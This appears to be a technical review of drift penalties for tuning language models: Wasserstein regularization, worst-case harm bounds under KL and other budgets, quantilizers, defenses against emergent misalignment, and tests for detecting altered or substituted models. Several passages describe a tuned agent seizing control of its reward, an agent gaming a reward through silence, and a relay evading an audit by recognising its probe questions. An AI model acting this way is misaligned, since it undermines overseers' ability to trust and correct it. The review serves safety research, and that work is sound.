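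Suppose the distance in meaning is 0.1 between "cat" and "kitten", 0.4 between either of those and "dog", and 1 between any of the three and "table". Turning the base into the kitten model means moving a probability of 0.3 out of "cat" and 0.1 out of "dog", and moving 0.3 into "kitten" and 0.1 into "table". If all of the cat share goes to "kitten" and the dog share goes to "table", the total of probability times distance is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. If the dog share goes to "kitten" instead, 0.1 of the cat share has to go to "table", and the total rises to 0.16.

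We can prove that no plan moves probability a shorter average distance by giving each word a score: 0 for "cat" and "dog", 0.1 for "kitten" and 1 for "table". No two scores differ by more than the distance between their words, so a plan's average distance is at least the amount by which it raises the average score. Going from the base to the kitten model raises the average score by 0.13, which is therefore the minimum. The same scores give a minimum of 0.31 for the table model.

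Wasserstein distance also stays finite where KL doesn't. If the base always said "cat" and the tuned model always said "kitten", reverse KL would be infinite and TV would be at its maximum of 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1.

### How Wasserstein Policy Regularization works

Na and colleagues used this idea to build a drift penalty for RLHF called Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR). It compares tokens using their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent them. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and WPR defines the distance between two tokens as the straight-line distance between their embeddings in the base model. At each position in an answer, WPR uses these token distances to calculate how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are. The penalty is the sum of the results across all positions.

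Solving the exact transport problem at every token would take far too long, so WPR uses the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version:

min Σ P(y, y′) c(y, y′) − H(P)/λ

H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the plan spreads probability over many pairs of tokens. The best plan then has the form u(y) · exp(−λ c(y, y′)) · v(y′). The Sinkhorn algorithm finds u and v by alternately rescaling the plan's rows and columns until their totals match the two models' token probabilities.

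A large λ means little smoothing. For a closely related form of the distance, *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) bounds the error by (log n)/λ for n tokens, which is about 0.06 at WPR's settings. With a small λ, the entropy term means the smoothed distance is no longer smallest when the two models match. In the four-word example with λ = 10, it is smallest when about a quarter of the probability on "cat" has moved to "kitten", and vice versa. In the same example at WPR's λ of 100, the shift would be negligible.

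The smoothed problem also has dual variables, φ(y) = log u(y)/λ, which WPR uses as its penalty. It subtracts βφ from the reward for each token, whereas a KL penalty subtracts β log w. For the kitten model, log w is 1.39 for "kitten" and 0.69 for "table", so the KL penalty is heavier on "kitten", the harmless word. The values of φ are 0.1 for "kitten" and 1 for "table", so WPR penalizes "table" more.

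A token's penalty is the rate at which the distance grows as that token becomes more likely, so the penalty has the right gradient at any single position. *On Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning and the Fokker-Planck equation* (2017) had already proposed using this fact to train policies. Na and colleagues say that WPR's penalty equals the full objective up to a constant, but that term depends on the text so far, which the model wrote. The penalty on an early token therefore doesn't fully account for the drift that follows it. The printed algorithm also reverses the sign of φ, although the code is presumably correct, since the reported penalties rise with KL.

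WPR uses two shortcuts to reduce computation. It stores transport costs only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbours, and treats all other costs as infinite. It tracks only the 128 most likely tokens under each model, plus the one sampled, and groups the rest together. With these shortcuts, training takes 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory rises from 64 to 79 GB. But the infinite costs partly remove the advantage of a finite distance, and they make all words outside a token's neighbourhood equally distant from it.

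### Does it train better models?

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. GPT-4o compared each alternative's answers with those of a model trained with a reverse KL penalty. The table gives the share of 250 comparisons that each alternative won.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 4% | 56% |
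| Jensen–Shannon | 20% | 42% |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 30% | 52% |
| Total variation | 5% | 38% |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% |
| Wasserstein | 61% | 62% |

The formula Na and colleagues use may explain their poor f-divergence results more simply than the exploding probability ratios they blame. They subtract f(w)/w from the reward. This term averages to the right divergence but, as with k3 in the reward, its gradient is wrong for everything except reverse KL. For example, a forward KL penalty should raise the probability of a token that has become too rare. In this formula, a token at a tenth of its base probability gets a penalty of 23 and an unchanged token gets none, so training makes the rare token even rarer. The other four f-divergences in the table have the same fault, so the only fair comparison is with reverse KL.

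WPR also beat reverse KL in other tests, but by less. It won 56% of comparisons when used to tune Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on dialogue and 53% when used to tune Gemma-7B on summaries. On APPS, a set of programming problems, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% on the first try with WPR and 8.3% with KL.

It is also unclear whether meaning explains the lead. During training, the Wasserstein penalty correlated at 0.92 with the KL penalty. Its correlation with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. Taking the costs from the larger Gemma-7B's embeddings lowered the win rate on summaries from 61% to 56%, and running the Sinkhorn algorithm for 30 rounds instead of 10 lowered it to 54%. These drops could be noise, but if the gain came from the costs and the distance, improving them should have raised the win rate. A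 good control would shuffle the costs among the tokens, which would remove the meaning but leave the rest of the method unchanged.

Na and colleagues judged the dialogue only on helpfulness. They didn't test safety, forgetting or overoptimization, which are the usual reasons for limiting drift.

### Other penalties that use distance

Wasserstein limits were used earlier in other kinds of reinforcement learning, where the cost is often easier to choose. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, used one to cap each training step. In their small grid world, where a player can go left, go right or pick something up, they set the cost between left and right at 1 and all other costs at 4. The Wasserstein limit then let a single step switch left to right in several places, while a KL limit of the same size allowed the switch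 in only one, so training with the Wasserstein limit found the best policy sooner. For robots, *JKO-GRPO* (2026) uses the squared Wasserstein distance between action distributions, which makes sense when nearby movements have similar effects.

Evidence from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, is mixed. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared penalties based on KL, Wasserstein distance and a kernel distance called maximum mean discrepancy, and found that they performed about equally well. In *BRAC+* (2021), the kernel distance failed on records that mixed two styles of behaviour, because it penalised actions outside the record only lightly. The method used to compute a distance also matters. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025), the optimal transport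 method scored 178 on a set of simulated kitchen tasks, while a Wasserstein penalty computed with an adversarial network scored 50.

Some work on language models compares hidden states, the internal activations from which a model computes its next token. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, point out that "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" in tokens but far from "Good morning to you", which has a similar meaning. WPR also has this problem because it compares single tokens that follow the same text, not whole sentences. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the tuned model's hidden states from the base's, and train the tuned model to make them harder to distinguish. Adding this to DPO-style training improved scores on AlpacaEval 2.0. But the classifier compares the two collections of hidden states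 as a whole, so in principle a model could swap its states for two prompts without being penalized.

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) put a Sinkhorn penalty on hidden states while training a 1-billion-parameter model, and its TruthfulQA score rose by 12 points, to 32%. They also added a reward for encoding written principles, so the gain is weak evidence for the Sinkhorn penalty. Training can also minimize a distance between features instead of using it to limit drift. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained models to match the average features of reference answers. They found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left models further from those averages than the base model was.

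### What a small distance guarantees

Wasserstein distance does support a limit on harm. Let h(y) be a harm score, and suppose that changing one answer into another changes the score by at most L times the cost of the change. A score like this is called Lipschitz, with constant L. Then

change in average harm ≤ L × Wasserstein distance

The bound holds because, for any plan P that turns the base's answers y into the tuned model's answers y′, the average harm changes by the sum of P(y, y′)(h(y′) − h(y)), which is at most L times the average distance between y and y′ under P. The plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound.

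The four-word prices are a harm score with L = 1. If "table" is the worst answer, the table model raises average harm by exactly 0.31. Whenever the costs behave like ordinary distances, some score with L = 1 reaches the limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this fact to define Wasserstein distance as the largest gap between two distributions' average scores, over all scores with L = 1. The earlier TV limit is the special case where every change costs 1. A cost based on meaning improves on that limit only if answers with a low cost between them also cause similar harm.

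### Opposites can be close together

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives an example of two instructions with similar embeddings and opposite meanings. A rewrite turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from anyone with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.9608. If the cost is 1 minus this similarity, a model that always gives the second instruction is only 0.039 away from one that always gives the first. If harm goes from 0 to 1 between them, L must be at least 25, so the guarantee no longer limits harm at a distance of 0.04. Some faithful rewrites in the same tests were further away, with a similarity of 0.87 and therefore a distance of 0.13.

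The example comes from an audit of a deployed agent system's "drift guard", which was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The guard missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Its threshold was far too loose, but no threshold would have got more than 58% right, and guessing would get 50%. When the amount of rewording was the same, the two best of nine embedding setups told reversals of meaning from paraphrases 79% to 90% of the time. But in real text a reversal usually changes fewer words than a paraphrase, and the guard did no better than chance even with one of the best models. The audit is small, with one author and one deployed system.

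Larger tests show the same weakness in a milder form. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested whether embeddings put a sentence closer to its negation or to another sentence that people had rated for similarity to it. When people rated the other sentence as roughly similar, the embeddings put the negation closer about half the time. When people rated it as very similar, the embeddings put it closer than the negation 77% of the time.

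WPR defines its costs between tokens, where the problem has been known for longer. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) explains that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often land in the same cluster because they belong to the same subject. Using a deeper layer may not help. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found a modest gap between synonyms and antonyms in Pythia's token embeddings and none in its later layers. The later layers still contained the distinction, but recovering it required a probe trained for that purpose.

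Measuring drift in meaning can also miss important changes in code. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared functions that had a security flaw with their patched versions and found that the similarity was typically 0.97 to 0.99. A tuned model that put the flaws back would therefore show almost no drift.

The choice of cost therefore largely determines the answer. Defining the cost of a change as the difference in harm makes L equal to 1, but a developer who can score harm can compare the average scores of the two models' answers and doesn't need a transport distance. The distance would be most useful for harms that nobody can score yet, but nobody knows L for those harms.

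## What can a drift budget guarantee about rare harmful behaviour?

A budget on the maximum ratio keeps rare harmful behaviour rare, a budget on chi-squared does so only partly, and a reverse KL budget large enough for useful tuning does not. Each budget covers only the prompts on which someone measured the drift. It also limits only the change from the base model, so harmful behaviour that was already common in the base can stay common.

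Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and a developer caps the drift at B. How high can the tuned model's probability of giving one, p′, be?

### The most harm each budget allows

Merging answers never increases an f-divergence, so we can sort all answers into harmful and harmless. The drift is then at least

p · f(p′/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

A tuned model has exactly this much drift if it multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by p′/p and scales all the others down by the same factor. The highest possible p′ is therefore the value at which this expression equals B. For chi-squared, that is p + √(B·p(1 − p)). For TV it is p + B, and for forward KL it is very close to 1 − e^−B when p is tiny. For reverse KL and Jeffreys it has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. A maximum-ratio budget, which isn't an f-divergence, gives e^B·p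 directly.

| Measure | Budget | Most harm if p is one in a million | Most harm if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Reverse KL | 10 | 76% | 52% |
| Forward KL | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Maximum-ratio | 1 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a billion |

A reverse KL of 10 nats averages only 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer. If the base does harm with probability p, making that harm certain takes log(1/p) nats, or 13.8 nats when p is one in a million. Because of the logarithm, a much safer base helps little. Cutting p to one in a billion lowers the maximum probability of harm that 1 nat allows only from 9.5% to 5.9%. With forward KL or TV, that maximum hardly falls at all.

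A developer could choose a much smaller KL budget, but guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million harm becomes at most ten times as likely would require a budget of 0.000014 nats for the whole answer. Picking the better of two answers from the base model already uses 0.19 nats.

These are worst cases, in which the tuned model uses its entire drift budget to make the harmful behaviour more likely. Most training gives the model no incentive to do this, but a guarantee must also hold when a faulty reward happens to favour the harmful answer.

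### Budgets that allow the same useful change

The same number in the table can be a stricter budget under one divergence than under another. It is fairer to compare budgets that are each just high enough to permit the same useful tuning. The next table makes this comparison using best-of-8 sampling and a harmful behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model.

| Measure | Budget that just permits best-of-8 | Most harm allowed |
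|---|---|---|
| Maximum-ratio | 2.1 | 8 in a million |
| Chi-squared | 3.3 | 0.18% |
| Reverse KL | 1.2 | 11% |
| Jeffreys | 6.1 | 45% |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 65% |
| Forward KL | 4.9 | 99% |

Best-of-8 can't raise the rate of harm above 8 in a million. The other figures show how much worse a different policy could be within the same budget.

The table omits Wasserstein distance because its limit on harm, given earlier, depends on the transport costs. With the costs that put the two opposite drug instructions close together, a budget of 0.01 allows the probability of harm to rise by about 26 percentage points.

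### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces a design by Jessica Taylor that caps the ratio. The motivating example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash. Instead of maximizing the reward, Taylor's quantilizer ranks the base's answers by reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base's probability, and samples from those in the base's proportions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, in which answers tied at the threshold also share probability in the base's proportions.

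A quantilizer makes each answer above a reward threshold 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model, and gives each answer below the threshold zero probability. If q is 1%, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model can rise to at most one in 10,000, however wrong the reward is. Among all policies that make no answer more than 1/q times as likely, the quantilizer has the highest average reward, because it gives the best answers as much probability as that limit allows.

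Best-of-N sampling gives the same kind of guarantee. The reward model can pick a harmful answer only if one appears among the N draws from the base, and the chance of that is at most N·p, where p is the chance that a single draw is harmful. Nobody can check every answer a trained model might give for a large ratio between its tuned and base probabilities. Best-of-N doesn't need this check, because the cap follows from the sampling procedure.

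For ordinary rewards, the loss in performance is modest. If rewards under the base follow a bell curve, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% raises the average by 2.67 standard deviations. Its reverse KL is 4.6 nats, and the best policy with the same KL raises the average by 3.03, so the developer gives up about an eighth of the possible gain. In return, the upper bound on harm falls from 38% to 0.01%.

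Like a chi-squared penalty, the same quantilizer reduces performance much more when the valuable answers are also rare. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the quantilizer solves it at most 10% of the time.

The cap also has to apply to whole plans. If an agent quantilizes each step separately with a cap of 100, a harmful plan that needs three unusual steps can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Limits on each round of tuning or each training step compound in the same way. Ten updates, each with a maximum-ratio budget of 1, can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 2.2%.

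*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also raises several objections. Someone has to supply a trustworthy base, estimate its expected error and choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer that improves itself or builds another agent has no particular reason to make the result a quantilizer.

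### Published guarantees based on KL

Most published guarantees for tuned language models use Pinsker's inequality instead. If KL is the average over prompts of the reverse KL for whole answers, then

tuned harm ≤ base harm + √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality gives this for each prompt. The square root is concave, so averaging over prompts preserves it.

The bound doesn't depend on how rare the harm was, so it is very loose for rare harms. For a one-in-a-million harm, it allows a rise of 71 percentage points at 1 nat, while the exact calculation gives a probability of at most 9.5%. At 0.02 nats, the bound allows a rise of 10 points and the exact maximum is 0.29%. The exact calculation requires an upper limit on p. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million requires about three million answers from the base, none of them harmful.

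*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) publishes a bound of this kind for services that let customers tune a model on their own data. It uses a guardrail, a separate model that detects unsafe text, to score each training answer a few tokens at a time. The tuned model learns to imitate the text that looks safe, while a KL penalty holds it near the base on text that looks unsafe. The published bound on the tuned model's harm is base harm + √(2·KL) + the guardrail's worst miss rate. The appendix proves a tighter KL term, √(KL/2), and shows that this term alone covers any increase in harm over the base, so the guardrail term only loosens the bound.

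Training with this method doesn't ensure that the KL in the bound is small. The loss barely penalizes drift on text that the guardrail scores as safe. It also measures KL along the customer's example answers, while the bound uses KL along the tuned model's own answers. The paper does derive a limit on KL from the loss, but it divides the loss by the smallest penalty weight. At the paper's settings, one piece of text with a safety score of 0.999 would multiply the loss by 2,000.

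The method nevertheless works well in the experiments. After ordinary tuning on a wholly harmful dataset, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave safe replies to only 3% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. With the new method it gave safe replies to 89%, close to the original model's 90%. But the KL term probably doesn't act as the theorem suggests. In a separate test on mixed data, quadrupling its weight lowered the safety score from 95% to 82%.

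### Prompts that nobody measured

All these bounds compare the two models on the prompts where harm is counted. *TMS* proves such a bound for any score between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't cover the paper's own KL figures because they come from the new task's prompts.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse more harmful requests. Every training request came with a system prompt that told the model to follow a safety policy. They tested the model without that prompt, since users of an open model may not include one. Their GRPO run had a KL penalty, but it measured drift only with the safety prompt present. They conclude that the run's small KL values do not limit how much harm could change in chats without that prompt.

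The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but the answers averaged 750 to 790 tokens, so KL for a whole answer could be about 1.5 nats. The bound is then 87 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing, even with the safety prompt. Using the per-token figure by mistake would give a bound of only 3 points. The logged KL is also not an exact estimate, because the sampling settings differed from the distribution used to compute it.

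In plain chat, the GRPO model gave unsafe responses to 15.2% of harmful requests, compared with 15.4% before training. But its score on a set of maths problems fell from 93% to 88%, even though the logged KL was low.

A different method did reduce the unsafe rate, to 9.9%. It tries random changes to the weights, keeps the direction that scores well, and pulls the weights back toward their starting values. Without the pull, the rate fell only to 13.8%. The pull doesn't depend on any choice of prompts, which may be an advantage. But Latif and colleagues didn't estimate how sensitive harm is to changes in the weights, which is needed to turn a limit on weight changes into a limit on harm. They also trained only one model with each method.

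Harm can depend on context even when the weights don't change. In the same study, turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised its rate of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. A developer who measured harm in one mode would have the wrong p for the other.

A limit on average drift, even over the right prompts, still allows a large change on a few of them. Suppose 1% of prompts ask about explosives, and tuning uses an average budget of 0.1 nats entirely on those. Each of them can then drift by 10 nats, enough to raise the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to 76%. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this.

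Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, deliberately use an average limit, because later tuning usually changes a model a lot on some prompts and little on others. They train a model to keep a high reward under the worst change within a KL budget ρ, which in practice means giving extra weight to its lowest-scoring answers. When ρ is small enough, the worst average reward is approximately

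average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

This formula underestimates how likely a rare harm can become, so its limit, though much lower than Pinsker's, is not a guarantee. For a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model and a drift budget of 1 nat, the formula gives a maximum probability of 0.14%, but the true maximum is 9.5%. The approximation fails when the worst case multiplies a rare answer's probability by a large factor.

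They also measured how much KL ordinary tuning produces, using five safety-trained models tuned on school maths problems with a wide range of settings. Safety scores fell as drift grew, though less in larger models. Most runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, which Sabbaghi and colleagues adopt as their main budget. At that rate, the KL accumulated over 46 tokens is enough to make a one-in-a-million harm certain.

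Measuring on a broader set of prompts helps. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the measured set, the average KL in use is at most ten times the measured average. But if the set omits a kind of prompt that occurs in use, the measured average puts no limit on the average KL in use.

### When the base is itself a learned predictor

So far p has been a known, small number. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that for unfamiliar harmful acts it may be much larger than people expect. Developers trust the behaviour of the people the base learned to predict, and those people might never do the harmful thing. But a good predictor can't be sure of that in a situation it has never seen, so it gives the act some probability, which reinforcement learning can increase.

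The directions of KL make this worse. Training a predictor keeps KL(people‖base) small, and a drift budget keeps KL(tuned‖base) small, but neither limits KL(tuned‖people). If people never do something and the base does it 1% of the time, KL(people‖base) is only about 0.01 nats. A tuned model identical to the base then has zero drift, but KL(tuned‖people) is infinite.

Their main theorem uses an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every program that could explain its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts people well can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to maximizing the reward if some event E happens. Until E first happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. If the instruction takes k more bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^−k of the original's weight.

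When E happens, an agent can start maximizing the reward and continue indefinitely while adding at most k·log 2 nats to its total divergence from the base model. Here k is a length in bits that depends on how simple the event, the reward and one number needed for the search are. If k is 20 bits, the limit is about 13.9 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. If the highest rewards come from something dangerous, such as seizing control of the reward itself, a drift budget large enough to allow the switch also allows that behaviour.

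They don't conclude that another divergence would do better. They prove that with a TV budget, only the actions that maximize expected reward gain probability, even if the base model imitates people perfectly. A KL budget at least prevents the tuned model from taking actions to which the base model gives zero probability.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher, the unmodified model played a student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's architecture enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

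With a drift budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and short turns leave room for many replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo picked the base model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

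Under a KL budget of 10 nats, a tuned model can make an event certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their KL per token was lower. A per-token limit would have been misleading here.

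This experiment is good evidence that a model tuned from a predictor can reach simple, inhuman patterns with little drift. It is weaker evidence for the catastrophic case, because silence is harmless and its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing the reward, as the theorem requires. The idealized predictor is also far from any real model, and many base models today have already had other training after prediction.

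One proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations give an act probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0, the pessimistic predictor gives it 0, while an average would be about 0.03. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the predictor never gives an act a higher probability than the actual probability that people would do it. A KL budget measured from this predictor is therefore at least as strict as one measured from people's actual behaviour.

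The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. These requests become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying this close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

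### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

A KL penalty can reduce harm in practice even when it guarantees nothing. The clearest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets, with and without a KL penalty computed on the training examples. They then asked each tuned model 24 general questions and some questions from the training subject. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned.

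| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Training subject, no penalty | Training subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL penalty removed at least nine-tenths of the general misbehaviour, although the data used to compute it included none of the general questions. The remaining rate was still 5 to 28 times the original model's 0.08%. The reduction is a big improvement for a common failure, but 24 questions can't reveal a one-in-a-million harm.

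Kaczér and colleagues count the fall in the last two columns as a drawback, even though it looks like a benefit, because it shows that the penalty impedes learning regardless of what the data contain. They found the same effect on a harmless task, algebra in which the operation symbols swap meanings. Ordinary tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, but with the penalty the model scored no better than before tuning.

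The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on school maths, accuracy rose from 66% before training to 88% with a KL penalty and 91% without one. The swapped algebra may be an extreme case, since it requires answers that contradict what the base model learned.

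Mixing in a small amount of good data worked better overall. The best version added 5% more examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. General misbehaviour fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the swapped algebra. However, 11% to 15% of its answers were incoherent, compared with 2% or less for the KL-trained model.

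The protection may also be short-lived. Soligo and others (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. A provider can enforce a penalty in its own tuning service, but not on people who have downloaded the weights.

### If the base is already unsafe

A drift budget can guarantee at best that a tuned model is as safe as its base. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests before any further tuning, so zero drift guarantees only that it stays at that rate. A budget of 1 nat allows the rate to rise as high as 42% if it limits the maximum ratio, and 79% if it limits reverse KL.

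A base model can also look safe only because testers didn't try the wordings that elicit harm. In the study by Latif and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13% of harmful requests as originally written, and with 92% under the most effective of 20 ways of rewording them. For those reworded requests, p is far above one in a million, and even a strict cap on the ratio allows the tuned model to produce harm with certainty.

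Most drift budgets do at least leave room to remove harmful behaviour. Removing every harmful response from VibeThinker on the tested requests would take only 0.17 nats of reverse KL, because the other responses would become 1.18 times as likely. Even for the reworded requests to Qwen, it would take 2.5 nats. Forward KL and Jeffreys are the exceptions, because removing every harmful response would make both infinite.

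## Can a divergence tell an auditor that a model has changed in a way that matters?

An auditor can use a divergence to detect that a model has changed, and sometimes to measure by how much, but not to judge whether the change is for the worse. For that, the auditor has to choose a behaviour and measure it before and after the change. The auditor's options also depend on access. A developer has the weights, but an outsider often has only the text that a paid service returns.

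| Question | With both models' weights | With token probabilities | With sampled text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it changed at all? | Compare the files | Compare probabilities for the same text | Test whether two samples differ |
| By how much? | Any divergence, on any prompts | KL | A distance between samples or between behaviour scores |
| For the worse? | Behaviour tests and internal readings | Behaviour tests | Behaviour tests |

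In the middle column, the direction of KL determines whether an auditor can estimate it. Suppose the auditor has the base model's weights, and the service returns the probability that the tuned model gave each token it wrote. The auditor can then estimate reverse KL but not forward KL, which needs the tuned model's probabilities for text that the base wrote.

### Has anything changed?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for people who buy access to a model and want to know whether the seller has altered it. The test samples answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. It then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the models match, answers from different models should agree as often as answers from the same model. The shortfall is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

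MMD = agreement within the first sample + agreement within the second − 2 × agreement between them

To find out how large a shortfall chance alone produces, the test recomputes it many times with both samples drawn from the trusted copy.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%), with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarks and lower numerical precision. The test also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

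Up to a constant, the MMD in this test is the sum of (p − q)² over every token at every position, where p and q are the probabilities that each model's output has that token there. On the three-answer prompt, with each answer a single token, it is 0.46 for model A, which dropped a good answer, and 0.015 for model B, which promoted a bad one, so the test counts A's change as 31 times as large. The test also ignores which tokens occur together. If the base outputs "Yes, safe" and "No, unsafe" equally often, and the tuned model outputs "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe" equally often, the MMD is zero.

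A larger MMD doesn't reliably mean a worse model either. On HumanEval, the MMD between two versions explained 39% of the variation in their accuracy difference. In one pair, both versions failed nearly every problem, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, so the MMD was high and the difference in accuracy was small.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler prompts to test relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can substitute a cheaper model. The test sends five trivial questions, such as a request to pick a number from a list, 50 times each, because models have stable and distinctive preferences among such options. For each question, it compares the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers from the real model using Pearson's chi-squared statistic. This statistic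 is a multiple of chi-squared divergence with the two samples' pooled frequencies in the denominator instead of the base's, which keeps it finite. A formula then combines the five results so that strong evidence from one question can outweigh weak evidence from the rest.

The researchers tried every substitution among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost five cents or less. But the test also reacts to changes other than substitution. When a relay served the real DeepSeek Flash but added an instruction to answer directly, in lowercase or in JSON, the test raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. A relay that recognises the five questions could also evade the test by sending them to the real model and everything else to the cheap one.

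With n sampled answers, any test's chance of detecting a change can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most n times the total variation (TV) between the two models. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000 and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. TV is then about 0.0001, so no test with 250 samples and a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the change more than 7.5% of the time. A clean result from a small audit is therefore almost no evidence about rare harms, whichever statistic the auditor uses.

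### How much has it changed?

Almost any update will fail a test for exact equality if the sample is large enough, so an auditor may prefer to allow some change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows change up to a tolerance, ε. The test compares a behaviour score, such as the toxicity of each answer, instead of the answers themselves.

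The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and sends each prompt to both models. A scorer rates the two answers b and b′, and the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε, so the wealth can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. This means the auditor can check after every batch, stop at any time, and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate within that limit.

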